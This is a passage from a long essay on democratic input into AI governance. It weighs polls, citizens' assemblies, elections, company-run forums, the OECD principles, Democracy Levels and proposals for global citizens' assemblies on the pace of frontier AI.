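The public might also make better decisions. Page and Shapiro used Condorcet's jury theorem to defend polls. If each person has a 55% chance of being right and judges independently, a majority of 101 people will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. But Steingrüber and Baum note that the theorem can also support relying on experts. A majority of 15 experts who are each right 70% of the time will be right 95% of the time. And if a misleading story leaves each member of the public with a 45% chance of being right, a majority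 of 1,001 will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, so it is hard to use in an argument that began from doubt about whether questions of value have one. It is more useful for questions of fact, but the public is poorly informed on many facts about AI, as were many participants in Meta's forum even after their briefing. The case for asking people is stronger when the question is how a system affects their own lives.

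Steingrüber and Baum, who lean towards combining the two, leave open which parts of a decision each should make.

### Are existing institutions enough?

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI. He argues that AI governance doesn't create a new need for democratic approval, and that new forms of participation would duplicate existing institutions. He also argues that they would use up resources in ways that lead to injustice, create their own moral blind spots, and be the wrong remedy for problems such as discriminatory algorithms. He would rather make the agencies and executives that carry out public decisions more democratic.

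The objection about resources is serious because the people an unfair algorithm harms often have little money or free time, which makes them the least able to spend four days in an assembly. *The urban right to AI* (2026) answers that cities already pay for consultation on physical infrastructure, and that a harmful AI system can cost more than consulting people beforehand. That is a good argument for consultation on high-risk systems, such as those police use in public spaces, but it wouldn't justify an assembly on every chatbot a council buys.

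Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, reply to the claim that existing institutions are enough by arguing that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a legislature that requires generative AI systems to watermark their output hasn't thereby decided that companies may replace translators with AI as long as the output has a watermark. They also point to Dutch municipalities, where civil servants have developed algorithms that affect citizens without any decision by elected politicians.

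Wielinga and Buijsman argue that people affected by an AI system should have a say in it even if their input doesn't improve the outcome, because without a say, they have no control in return over those who control the conditions of their lives. They accept that taking part is work and say organisers should pay for it. They would also focus more on who governs a system than on its design, because design demands more from participants.

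The municipal example is more convincing than the one about translators. A government that uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud is exercising public power, and somebody answerable to voters should have approved that use. But legislatures deliberately leave most business decisions to businesses. If every choice a law doesn't mention needed another democratic decision, the argument would apply to far more than AI.

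Himmelreich's position is weakest where no legislature represents the people affected. *Democratising AI* (2023) notes that existing democratic structures need few additions, but can get stuck in political disputes and apply only to decisions within democratic societies. A user in a dictatorship has no elected representative who could influence a chatbot's defaults. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks, but reject eight common arguments against it as misconceptions.

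### Should an assembly's decision bind everyone else?

Some supporters of minipublics want them to make decisions, not only give advice. They see a minipublic as both a mirror, because a lottery makes its members resemble the population, and a filter, because discussion improves their opinions. The philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that the filter undermines the mirror. Members may think like everyone else when they arrive, but the discussion is meant to let them change their minds. If they do, they can't claim to speak for people who still hold the opinions they gave up.

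Even an assembly that perfectly mirrored the public wouldn't reflect each individual. If it splits 60–40, the 40% have heard the same evidence as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion. A citizen outside the room can't tell which side they would have joined, so Lafont says that accepting the decision means deferring blindly. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she calls deference blind when someone has no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but someone who follows the advice of an organisation that shares their values doesn't, even if they know nothing about the subject.

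Her definition may allow more than she intends. She agrees with the political theorist Robert Goodin that deferring to a majority isn't blind for someone who has good reason to think that majority rule will give them their way most often. A person who doesn't know which side they would take has a 60% chance of being on the winning side of a 60–40 split, which gives them some reason, though not a very strong one, to expect the majority to agree with them.

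Members of a lasting minority, such as a small religious group, may already know that most people don't share their view of how a chatbot should discuss their faith. Lafont's argument is strongest on this kind of disagreement, where the same people can expect to lose each time. It is weaker on questions about which few people have firm convictions, such as how often a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI.

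James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien found that many people trust minipublics because the members are like them. *Democracy without Shortcuts*, an account of the debate over Lafont's book of the same name, describes their research. Lafont doesn't dispute that the members start out like the rest of the public, but she objects that discussion makes them less so.

A defender of assemblies could give up the claim that they mirror the public and argue instead that they make better decisions. Lafont replies that a panel might do better still if it included some foreign experts, or if it excluded biased people as courts do when they choose a jury. And if the public's uninformed opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to see why the public should be allowed to vote in elections.

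Lafont also doubts that good decisions will last if most people haven't heard the reasons for them. The philosopher Philip Pettit proposed that a commission including ordinary citizens control criminal sentencing, so that politicians couldn't exploit public anger after a horrific crime. Lafont answers that politicians couldn't easily bring back the death penalty in Europe, because most Europeans firmly reject it. A commission that learned the facts on everyone's behalf would leave the rest of the public as easy to stir up as before.

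Lafont supports using minipublics to challenge a majority. For example, privacy campaigners could ask the public to reconsider by pointing out that Americans in Meta's forum turned against the undisclosed use of past conversations, but they would still have to persuade people.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, would give assemblies much more power. *Can We Save Democracy?* (Nwanevu, 2026), a critical review of her book *Politics Without Politicians*, describes her ideal as a legislature of citizens chosen by lottery, with fairly frequent referendums and no elected politicians. In a passage quoted in the Kirkus review of the book, she concedes that electing representatives may have made sense two centuries ago, but thinks that educated citizens with access to information have outgrown it.

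Landemore argues that elections favour confident, ambitious and wealthy people, while a lottery also picks shy people who would never run. She adds that a varied group can outperform a group of the most able individuals on some difficult problems, because people in the varied group approach the problems in different ways. For example, a mathematician, a poet and a linguist might crack a code that three mathematicians couldn't.

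Nwanevu objects that deciding whether to have a death penalty is unlike cracking a code, which has a right answer. He also thinks Landemore's system would take power from ordinary people, because they would give up a vote for a chance of being selected by lottery. The United States has about 270 million adults. If a national assembly had 500 seats and drew new members every year, an adult would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being selected at some point in 60 years.

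Nwanevu asks which of two assemblies would represent the public if they reached different conclusions. Chance alone could make them differ. If 55% of the population would support a proposal after discussion, an assembly of 150 would still have a majority against it about one time in ten, and an assembly of 500 about one time in a hundred. A larger assembly makes a chance result less likely, but it doesn't remove the influence of a persuasive member or a biased facilitator.

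Landemore's case is strongest on issues where elected politicians have a personal stake, such as campaign finance rules. Leading the Future could spend millions against Alex Bores because he needed votes. Members of a body chosen by lottery don't run campaigns that anyone could fund or attack, though lobbyists could still try to persuade them. Her case for replacing elections altogether is much weaker. The French climate convention produced respectable proposals, but by her own account they were "comparable to what could have come out of a parliament," which gives little reason to abolish parliament.

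### What an election can settle

Elected legislators can claim an authority that members of a citizens' assembly lack, because nearly every adult citizen can vote for or against them and voters can later remove them. Legislators also have to fit decisions about AI with those about taxes, schools and everything else the government does. Evidence on whether policy follows opinion suggests they respond imperfectly to the public, but voters at least know who is responsible.

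Legislators can rarely tell from an election what voters want done about a single subject. If candidates X and Y disagree about prices, health care and AI, and people vote for whichever candidate they agree with on more of these, the winner's position on AI may not be the one most voters prefer.

| Share of voters | Prefer on prices | Prefer on health care | Prefer on AI | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
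| 20% | X | X | Y | X |
| 20% | X | Y | X | X |
| 20% | Y | X | X | X |
| 40% | Y | Y | Y | Y |

If voters choose the candidate they agree with on most issues, a candidate can win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer the opponent's position on AI, on prices and on health care. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. Real voters also give some issues more weight than others, and if they care little about AI, the result is even weaker evidence of what they want from it.

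In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. But Transformer wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits the polls where voters put other issues first.

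A Democrat who claims that voters demanded a particular AI bill is claiming too much. Transformer reported that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and industry groups did poorly, and said strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Politicians may well respond to these results, but the results are better evidence of which campaigns politicians now fear than of what most voters wanted.

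A local ballot measure on a data centre gives a much clearer answer, because it puts a single question to the people who would live nearby. If the measure is binding, officials also have to act on the result. But the vote may exclude some of the people affected. For example, a data centre could pay taxes to the town that votes on it while raising electricity prices across the region.

The result is also weak evidence of what residents think about AI in general. A resident who uses ChatGPT every day could vote against a data centre because of its noise. People can also oppose one in their own community without wanting the country to stop building them. If every town votes no, somebody at a higher level still has to decide where data centres should go.

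### Whether people accept decisions they lose

A binding decision works only if most of the people who opposed it go along with it, which political scientists call losers' consent. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether people accept a loss more readily after hearing from others. They asked 181 American online workers to vote on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, and arranged for all of them to lose each vote. Some participants saw a chart of other people's predicted views and could listen to recordings of those people describing their lives, while others saw only the result.

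The chart raised trust in the decisions by 0.71 standard deviations but willingness to comply by only 0.34, which fell just short of statistical significance. People's opinions on the proposals hardly changed. They also gave up nothing by going along with a simulated decision, so a real law that affected their pay would be a much harder test.

Those figures are for people who hadn't given an interview. Other participants had spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and beliefs. The interview made them feel more heard, but the chart raised their trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. This matters for citizens' assemblies, whose members invest far more. Members of France's climate convention judged the government's response harshly.

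The experiment also shows why trust is poor evidence of fairness. To make the losses believable, the researchers chose which people appeared on the chart so that the average view shown matched the announced result. The chart therefore increased trust in outcomes the researchers had fixed in advance, and a sponsor could use the same method to deceive people.

Wielinga and Buijsman describe older research in which people were more satisfied with a decision if they thought the process was fair, whether or not they liked the outcome. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, explaining how an algorithm divided goods among a group didn't make people think the division was fairer. They did think it was fairer when the group could discuss and change it, even though 80% of groups changed nothing. The power to change a result may matter more than an explanation, although the groups may also have discovered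 that the algorithm's division was hard to improve.

In a study by Martin and Waldman, people rejected algorithmic decisions made on arbitrary or morally dubious grounds, even when the outcome was good. But when the grounds were sound, they considered a favourable decision more legitimate than an unfavourable one. A fair process can make losing easier to accept, but it is unlikely to make losers as content as winners.

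### Matching the method to the decision

One common proposal divides the work between the public and experts. *The urban right to AI* proposes that residents set the objectives, limits and acceptable risks of AI systems in public spaces, while experts work out the technical details. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) similarly wants the public to define values and priorities and experts to implement them. Rose helped build Meta's forums with Stanford, so he has a stake in such forums.

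Separating technical choices from value choices is sensible but hard to maintain, because technical choices often involve values. Bachmann and colleagues accept that the details of a model's architecture are too specialised for the public to decide directly. But the architecture affects how much energy the model uses and how well people can explain its answers, and the public may care about both. An expert told to make a system accurate and fair must still decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The public should hear about that choice before the expert makes it.

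How much a result should decide also varies with the kind of decision.

| Decision | Suitable methods | What the result should do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities | Polls of a probability sample, with consultations to find missing issues | Guide what officials work on first |
| Choosing between defined options | Deliberative polls, or a ballot measure if the people affected can all vote | Serve as strong advice, or bind officials after a public vote |
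| Drafting rules | Citizens' assemblies and consultations | Supply proposals and objections that officials must answer |
| Fixing model defaults | Representative samples that judge specific answers | Set a starting point that users can change |

Polls work well for finding out the public's priorities, because people can say what worries them without knowing how a language model works. Pollsters should ask people to rank issues rather than rate each one. A consultation can then reveal problems the pollsters left off the list. Neither method shows which bill would solve the problem people rank first.

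Once officials have defined a few options, they can compare an ordinary poll with a deliberative one. If discussion only enlarges an existing majority, officials can follow that majority with some confidence. If discussion reverses the majority, they should say which opinion they are following and why.

Drafting a rule involves more than choosing between options. An assembly can suggest ideas, and a consultation can expose flaws in a draft. But a legislature, or an agency authorized by one, should make the final decision, because the rule will bind people who took no part in either.

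Model defaults need less agreement because users can change them. OpenAI's published criteria for judging answers predicted a group's combined preferences better than they predicted any one person's. Even a default based on well-measured preferences will therefore suit many people badly, and the best remedy is to let them change it.

Some limits, such as a refusal to help build biological weapons, have to apply to everyone, because letting users choose their own settings doesn't protect the people such a weapon might kill. A sample of 1,000 users can't authorise a company to relax a limit like that, however large the majority. Public input can still show where the limit blocks harmless requests, but setting the limit requires expert knowledge of the danger and, ideally, a law.

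### What a majority shouldn't decide

Suppose an algorithm makes hiring cheaper but wrongly rejects many applicants from an ethnic group that makes up 5% of the population. A proposal to allow it could win a large majority in a poll. It might also win in an assembly of 40, which would include about two people from the group. A bigger sample or a better briefing wouldn't give the majority the right to approve discrimination against those applicants. Laws against discrimination have to protect people however others vote, so courts need the power to enforce them.

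Wielinga and Buijsman argue that majority votes alone don't give minorities a proper hearing, and want organisers to make sure affected groups have representatives. That would help the group in this example explain the harm, but two or even ten members could still lose the vote, so representation can't replace a legal right.

The same problem can arise when a company trains a model on the majority's values. Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* criticises a version of democracy that looks for the good values most people supposedly share and then pushes minorities to live by them. A chatbot that treated one country's majority religion as the truth might reflect what most people there believe, but it would serve everyone else badly. A majority can reasonably choose the default tone of an answer about religion, but it has no comparable claim to decide what other people may ask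 or believe.

People disagree about what should count as a right, so protecting rights still leaves the public difficult questions to decide. A country could use Ireland's sequence of assembly, parliamentary committee and referendum to decide whether people have a right to a human review when an algorithm rejects them for a job. If it adopted that right, an employer couldn't refuse someone a review because a poll found that most people thought it unnecessary.

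## Who should commission, run and check the exercise

Parliament, the assembly's members and the voters each had a part in Ireland's decision on abortion, so no single body controlled the whole process. In most exercises on AI, one organisation does several of the jobs, and it is often the one with the most to gain from a particular answer.

### Eight jobs

Someone has to pay for the exercise, set the question, select the participants, choose the experts, moderate the discussion, analyse the answers, publish the results and respond to them. A sponsor can't delegate all of these jobs. In particular, only a body with the power to act can respond meaningfully. The risk depends on which of these jobs the same organisation does.

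| Jobs in the same hands | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paying and publishing | Only the welcome results come out | Nixon's White House released favourable polls and hid others |
| Paying and selecting participants | The sponsor hears mainly from its customers | Anthropic's interviews covered Claude users, though it also surveyed the general public |
| Setting the question and responding | The sponsor asks only about choices it is willing to leave open | OpenAI picked the prompts, then decided which proposals to adopt |
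| Choosing experts and benefiting from the advice | Members recommend what suits the organiser | EPFL's assembly named EPFL as a possible recipient of research funding |
| Analysing and publishing | Disagreement disappears from the summary | Canada's short summary left out the scepticism in its full one |

None of these cases proves bad faith. But when the people who teach the members also stand to gain from the result, outsiders can't rule out their influence, so even a result reached honestly looks suspect.

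The sponsor can easily hand over some of the jobs. A statistical office can draw the sample, and a contract can let the organiser publish everything by a fixed date, whatever the result. Letting someone else set the question is harder, because the sponsor may then have to respond on a subject it would rather avoid.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) recommends that companies and governments hire an outside organiser, and compares the role to that of a company supplying election systems. This helps, but the organiser's next contract usually depends on the body whose decisions the participants are judging. Paying the organiser in advance, from a fund the sponsor can't withdraw, would weaken that dependence.

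### What each kind of organiser can offer

| Organiser | Money | Access to decision-makers | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Plentiful | Direct, for its own products | Low | Can change its products quickly but can't bind rivals |
| Government | Public funds | Direct | Independent of companies, but often has a policy to defend | Can make rules for everyone, usually slowly |
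| University | Grants, sometimes from companies | Indirect | Depends on who pays | None |
| Nonprofit | Donations and grants, often short-term | Indirect | Depends on who pays | None |
| Standing public body | A regular public budget | A formal right to a response | Fairly high, though a legislature can abolish it | Usually can start a process but not decide |

Of the possible commissioners, only a government can require every platform to act. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, asking what to do about online scam advertisements that used AI-generated fakes. It then chose 447 people who matched the population to deliberate at tables of ten. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, explains in a transcript on archive.tw that participants had to convince the other nine people at their table before an idea could go further. That July, the legislature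 passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for advertising platforms.

A minister who ran a programme is not a neutral judge of it. There was also pressure to stop the scams before anyone deliberated. Governments can also steer an exercise towards a policy they already prefer, as Canada did by asking many questions that assumed its AI industry should grow.

Universities and nonprofits can ask questions that neither companies nor governments want to hear, but they then have to find someone who will act on the answers. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* argues that technology companies, experts and politicians can't settle such questions alone. That is a good reason to divide the jobs of commissioning, running and checking the exercise, but it leaves open who should have the final say.

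### The case for company sponsors

A company's strongest argument for having a role in the exercise is that it can change its product without waiting for a law. OpenAI began withdrawing a faulty ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, whereas Colorado spent two years arguing over its AI act and then replaced it. Companies also pay for exercises that might not otherwise happen.

They can also reach far more people than anyone else. Landemore points out in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Anthropic's AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 people in 159 countries in a single week. No government has a comparable way to talk with people in so many countries, though chatbot users are a self-selected part of the world's population.

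Ovadya and colleagues add that a company may lose less by sharing some decisions than by facing new regulation, an antitrust case or a loss of trust. They also think an outside decision could break internal deadlocks over sensitive subjects. These reasons are based on self-interest, so they are more believable as predictions of what companies might do. The same reasons suggest that a company's interest in sharing decisions will fade when regulators and customers stop pressing it.

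### Participation-washing

Critics use the term "participation-washing" for exercises that make an organisation look democratic without giving participants real influence. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 grant programme for democratic input, comes close to making this charge. OpenAI chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, but in Landemore's view the programme never grew to match the company's reach. Landemore also criticises Anthropic for not asking the public about its January 2026 constitution after its own experiment had shown that public input could work.

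Meta has run several large forums. The first, in 2022, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. Later forums covered chatbots and AI agents, but their published results don't mention any product that changed because of them. Landemore wants Meta to replace these one-off events with a permanent institution.

There is also some evidence that companies run these exercises for more than publicity. Anthropic put a principle on disability rights from its experiment into Claude 3. OpenAI published the proposals it rejected, with its reasons, which a company interested only in publicity could have left out. Looking for a cynical motive can miss the problem, since the researchers who run such projects may be sincere while the executives who control the products take little notice.

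A more useful test is what the company promised beforehand and whether it then did anything it hadn't already planned. By that standard, OpenAI's 2025 exercise achieved little, and Anthropic's experiment did somewhat better.

Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam write about the Obama administration and Singapore in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. They warn that governments' online platforms can also attract plenty of activity without giving people influence.

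Critics also object that a company shouldn't be making some of these decisions. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin replies that nobody elected Altman to make that trade, and that any better system must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A company can meet the first two conditions by choosing a good sample and publishing its data. It can't easily meet the third, because users who dislike its decision can stop using the product but can't remove the people who made the decision, and people who never used the product can do neither.

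### A council that sets its own agenda

The German-speaking Community of Belgium, a self-governing region of about 80,000 people, has gone further than most places in taking the choice of topic away from politicians. In 2019 its parliament voted unanimously to create a permanent Citizens' Council, with 24 members and a staff secretary.

The council chooses a subject and sets up a separate citizens' assembly to make policy recommendations on it. Each assembly has 25 to 50 members, who are drawn by lot from residents, and the council can call up to three a year. Politicians or any group of 100 residents may suggest topics, but the council decides. After an assembly reports, members of parliament and the responsible minister have to discuss its recommendations with it in public and give reasons for any they reject. The council then tracks what happens to those they accept.

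Council members serve for 18 months, and a third of them leave every six months, so each group learns from the one before. Former assembly members fill the vacancies by lottery.

This arrangement addresses Bourdieu's complaint about sponsors better than any safeguard in a company's exercise, because the people who choose the question are separate from those who write the answer and from the politicians who must respond. A permanent council can also notice when a minister quietly drops a promise. By contrast, the members of Ireland's jury on AI in healthcare had to write an open letter to get ministers' attention.

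The council has weaknesses too. Its members have volunteered twice, first for an assembly and then for the council, so they are probably even less typical of the public than the members of an ordinary assembly. Parliament can ignore the recommendations if it explains why, and it could repeal the law that created the council. The region controls subjects such as education but has no authority over the companies that build AI models, so the council could ask how schools should use chatbots but couldn't set rules for what the chatbots do.

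Paris also has a permanent assembly chosen by lottery. Claudia Chwalisz's essay in the Canadian centre's series examines how the assembly's members draft measures with the city. Joint drafting makes a proposal more likely to work in practice, but it also lets officials soften the proposal before the public sees it. Publishing the members' first draft alongside the final one would show whether officials had done so.

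The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more broadly that researchers pay too much attention to lotteries and short discussions and too little to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A permanent council partly answers this criticism because it doesn't disband after a few weekends. But a council of 24 people can't replace the parties, unions and campaign groups that can make it politically damaging to ignore a recommendation.

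### Safeguards for polls

The American pollsters' association, AAPOR, requires members under its code to disclose who paid for a poll, who conducted it, the exact wording of the questions, how they found respondents and how they weighted the answers. Members of the British Polling Council must publish detailed tables, including the questions in the order asked, within two working days of a result's release.

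The order is important, because nobody could tell from TechNet's headline figure on preemption that its poll had brought up China first.

These rules bind only members, and they don't require a sponsor to release a private poll. Suppose opinion on an AI bill is evenly divided and a campaign pays for five honest polls of 1,000 people each. Each poll has about a 10% chance of showing at least 52% support, so the chance that at least one of the five will is about 42% (1 − 0.897⁵). The campaign can publish the best one and disclose its methods in full without mentioning the other four.

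Sponsors could prevent this by registering a poll's questions and publication date before the first interview, as medical researchers register clinical trials. A campaign that uses polls to plan its advertising would refuse. Journalists could still give more weight to registered polls, since a sponsor's refusal to register would be informative.

Disclosure also depends on somebody checking the raw data, since a firm like Wedgewood Polls can invent that too. An auditor who could contact a few dozen respondents, under strict privacy rules, would have found the fraud much sooner.

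### Safeguards for deliberation

In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published principles for deliberative exercises that public authorities commission. Under these principles, the authority should announce the exercise before it starts and commit to responding to the recommendations. A team at arm's length from the authority should run the exercise and make the final decisions about procedure. Participants should hear a range of views, be able to ask for more information, and meet for at least four full days unless the organiser can justify a shorter time. The organiser should publish the materials and the source of its funding.

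EPFL's four-day assembly was long enough to meet the OECD's principles for deliberation, but Meta's weekend forum on chatbots wasn't. However, no authority had committed to responding to the EPFL assembly. The principles are voluntary and written for governments, so a company can call its exercise deliberative without following them.

Meta's forums used outside advisers to check the briefing materials. This is a real protection only if the sponsor doesn't choose all the advisers. An organiser could let a civil liberties group, an industry association and a union each appoint one, and let any adviser add a page of objections. Participants would then see any disagreements that remained. The materials would be longer and less tidy, but a single balanced text can hide the most important disagreement.

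Publishing the data lets outsiders test the organiser's interpretation, as BetaKit tried to do with Canada's consultation. Full transcripts of small assemblies could identify members or make them cautious about what they say. Publishing the proposals, votes and experts' presentations would give outsiders most of what they need without exposing individuals.

The sponsor should have a duty to respond to each recommendation with a decision and a reason, and to say when it will report on progress. This adds little work and would have improved nearly every exercise on AI so far. Officials can still satisfy the duty with empty phrases, but that is more embarrassing if they meet the participants again a year later, as Macron found when the climate convention graded his government's response.

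### Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues designed a scale for how much power an organisation has handed over. They based it on the levels engineers use to describe how much of the driving a human has handed over to a self-driving car.

| Level | What the public process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice, which the organisation interprets and uses as it likes |
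| 2 | Writes finished rules, which take effect unless the organisation vetoes or amends them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions, as long as they are feasible and within its remit |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition arises, such as the planned release of a model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how the public takes part, within a system of checks and balances |

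Nearly every company exercise so far belongs at level 1, including OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's public constitution. To reach level 2, OpenAI would have had to publish its grounds for rejecting a proposal before it saw any. This is a modest request, because OpenAI would have kept its veto and lost only the freedom to invent reasons afterwards.

An organisation can use different levels for different decisions, such as level 2 for releasing a model and level 4 for the rules on its behaviour. It can also make a decision binding for only two years, which would be sensible for anything about AI.

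A higher level isn't always better, because a binding process commits everyone to the participants' mistakes if they are unrepresentative or badly informed. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the results, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. An organisation that does badly on these should improve them before it hands over more power.

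The levels can mislead readers who ignore what a public body is allowed to decide. A company would reach level 3 by letting a panel chosen by lottery make a binding decision about its chatbot's greeting, even though almost nothing would depend on it. The scale also assumes that a public body gains powers in a fixed order. Belgium's Citizens' Council chooses topics and starts assemblies, powers that Ovadya and colleagues place at the top of the scale, but the assemblies' recommendations are only advisory.

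Some of the framework's creators work for organisations that run or sell these processes, and two worked at Meta. Their experience probably made the scale more practical, but letting organisers rate their own exercises with it would be unwise. An outside assessor should rate both what the sponsor promised and what it did. Macron's promise of "no filter" sounded like level 3, but the government treated the convention's work as advice.

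### Whom Americans would trust

The public's trust matters both for the body that runs an exercise and for the body that oversees AI, which may be different. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND, asking whom they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems. The options were the US government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or nobody.

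The respondents strongly favoured oversight and preferred the two kinds of partnership. Sargent and colleagues found the support for a multinational partnership striking because the same people had rated American dominance in AI as very important and viewed Chinese dominance very unfavourably.

People may like partnerships because no single member controls them, which would fit the case for dividing the jobs. But "multinational partnership" is vague. A respondent could picture the United States working with Britain and Japan, and support might fall if the question named China as a member. The survey didn't list a citizens' assembly as an option, so it can't show whether Americans would trust one.

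### Can prominent people speak for the public?

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI for society's benefit. Landemore objected that the statement gave the public no role. The omission would matter less if prominent people already shared the public's priorities.

Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared the views of AI "influencers" with those of the American public in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*. They took the views of 100 influencers from interviews in *Time* magazine's 2023 list of influential people in AI. They then recruited 330 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics, and had them choose between pairs of the influencers' hopes and fears. The choices produced a ranking from the public's highest priority (0) to its lowest (1).

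For each group of influencers, they averaged the public's rankings of the things the group had mentioned, counting each as often as it came up:

**misalignment = sum of (mentions × public's rank) / total mentions**

If the public ranked one fear at 0.1 and one hope at 0.9, a group that mentioned the fear three times and the hope once would score (3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.3. Random choices would give a score of 0.5, and lower scores mean closer agreement with the public.

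Influencers under 38 were closest to the public, followed by academics and people who weren't billionaires. Older influencers were furthest away, and billionaires and people working in Silicon Valley were also comparatively far. The women on the list didn't match women in the public sample well, and the same was true for people of colour. The organiser of an advisory board with varied members can't assume that each member speaks for a section of the public, though such a board may be desirable for other reasons.

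The comparison is rough. *Time* asked the influencers about their own work, while the public answered direct questions about hopes and fears. Participants could rank only a selection of what the influencers had mentioned, and they had read some of the influencers' views first. Only 11 of the 100 influencers were billionaires, so a few interviews could have changed the billionaires' score. Job losses were the most common theme among both influencers and the public, which suggests their concerns overlapped.

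Moreira and colleagues suggest that influencers emphasised regulation to distract from their interest in making money. The study counted what people said and collected no evidence about why they said it, so it can't test that claim. It better supports the narrower point that a sponsor who wants to know the public's priorities should ask the public.

### A citizens' track at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 as a regular meeting for governments and other groups. It met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet next in New York in 2027. The Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for ordinary people to have a recognised place in the Dialogue, through local community assemblies and deliberation between countries.

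About 30 organisations support the campaign, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups in India, Uganda and Morocco. Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, is its interim secretariat. It published a white paper in July, sent the UN recommendations for the next meeting, and held workshops in September to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

Connected by Data had earlier set out five ways to include citizens in global decisions about AI, which The Living Library lists:

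- a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports
- an independent global assembly
- a series of dialogues around the world
- a large exercise that uses technology to combine people's views
- adding AI to the agenda of assemblies on other subjects

The review of summits is probably the easiest to achieve, because it would build on a meeting that governments already attend. Its agenda would follow the governments' agenda, though, so citizens could comment on the governments' priorities but would struggle to add their own. An independent assembly could set its own agenda but would probably be harder to achieve.

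A network of local assemblies also has to combine its results. If 200 communities each choose their own question, someone at the centre will decide which themes count as shared, and will hold much of the power the campaign wants to spread. The toolkit could reduce that person's power by including a few questions that every assembly answers in the same form.

Even a successful track would give citizens a voice in a forum that can't make binding rules. The track's prospects also depend on who leads the UN. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of the next Secretary-General is critical, because António Guterres, who has pressed for human control of AI, is stepping down after a decade.

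### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. Both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Eleven days later, Landemore and Tang argued in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) that such promises couldn't stop the race, because the companies and the two leading governments all fear that a rival will continue. They proposed a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

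Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a "stag hunt." Hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only after losing faith in the others. Here are some invented values for one government:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow down** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

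If the government thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds, so a government that is confident enough in its rival will slow down without a world authority forcing it to. Landemore and Tang say this confidence requires verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They doubt that evaluators can reassure a rival government when the companies hire them and set the risk limits.

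The argument depends heavily on valuing a lead over a rival at 3. If a government values it at 5, racing is better whatever the rival does, and no witness will help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a lead that might ruin everyone. That may be true, but leaders in Washington and Beijing have to believe it. An assembly might help persuade them, but that is a different task from reassuring them.

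Members of an assembly also couldn't verify much themselves, so they would need technical inspectors to tell them whether a company had slowed down. Their more plausible role is to set the limits that inspectors apply, so that companies don't set their own.

**Selection.** If an assembly of 500 matched the world's population, about 90 members would come from India, 85 from China and 21 from the United States. This split would be fair to individuals, but American politicians could easily dismiss the assembly. Giving the United States and China more seats might win their attention, but it would make representation less equal.

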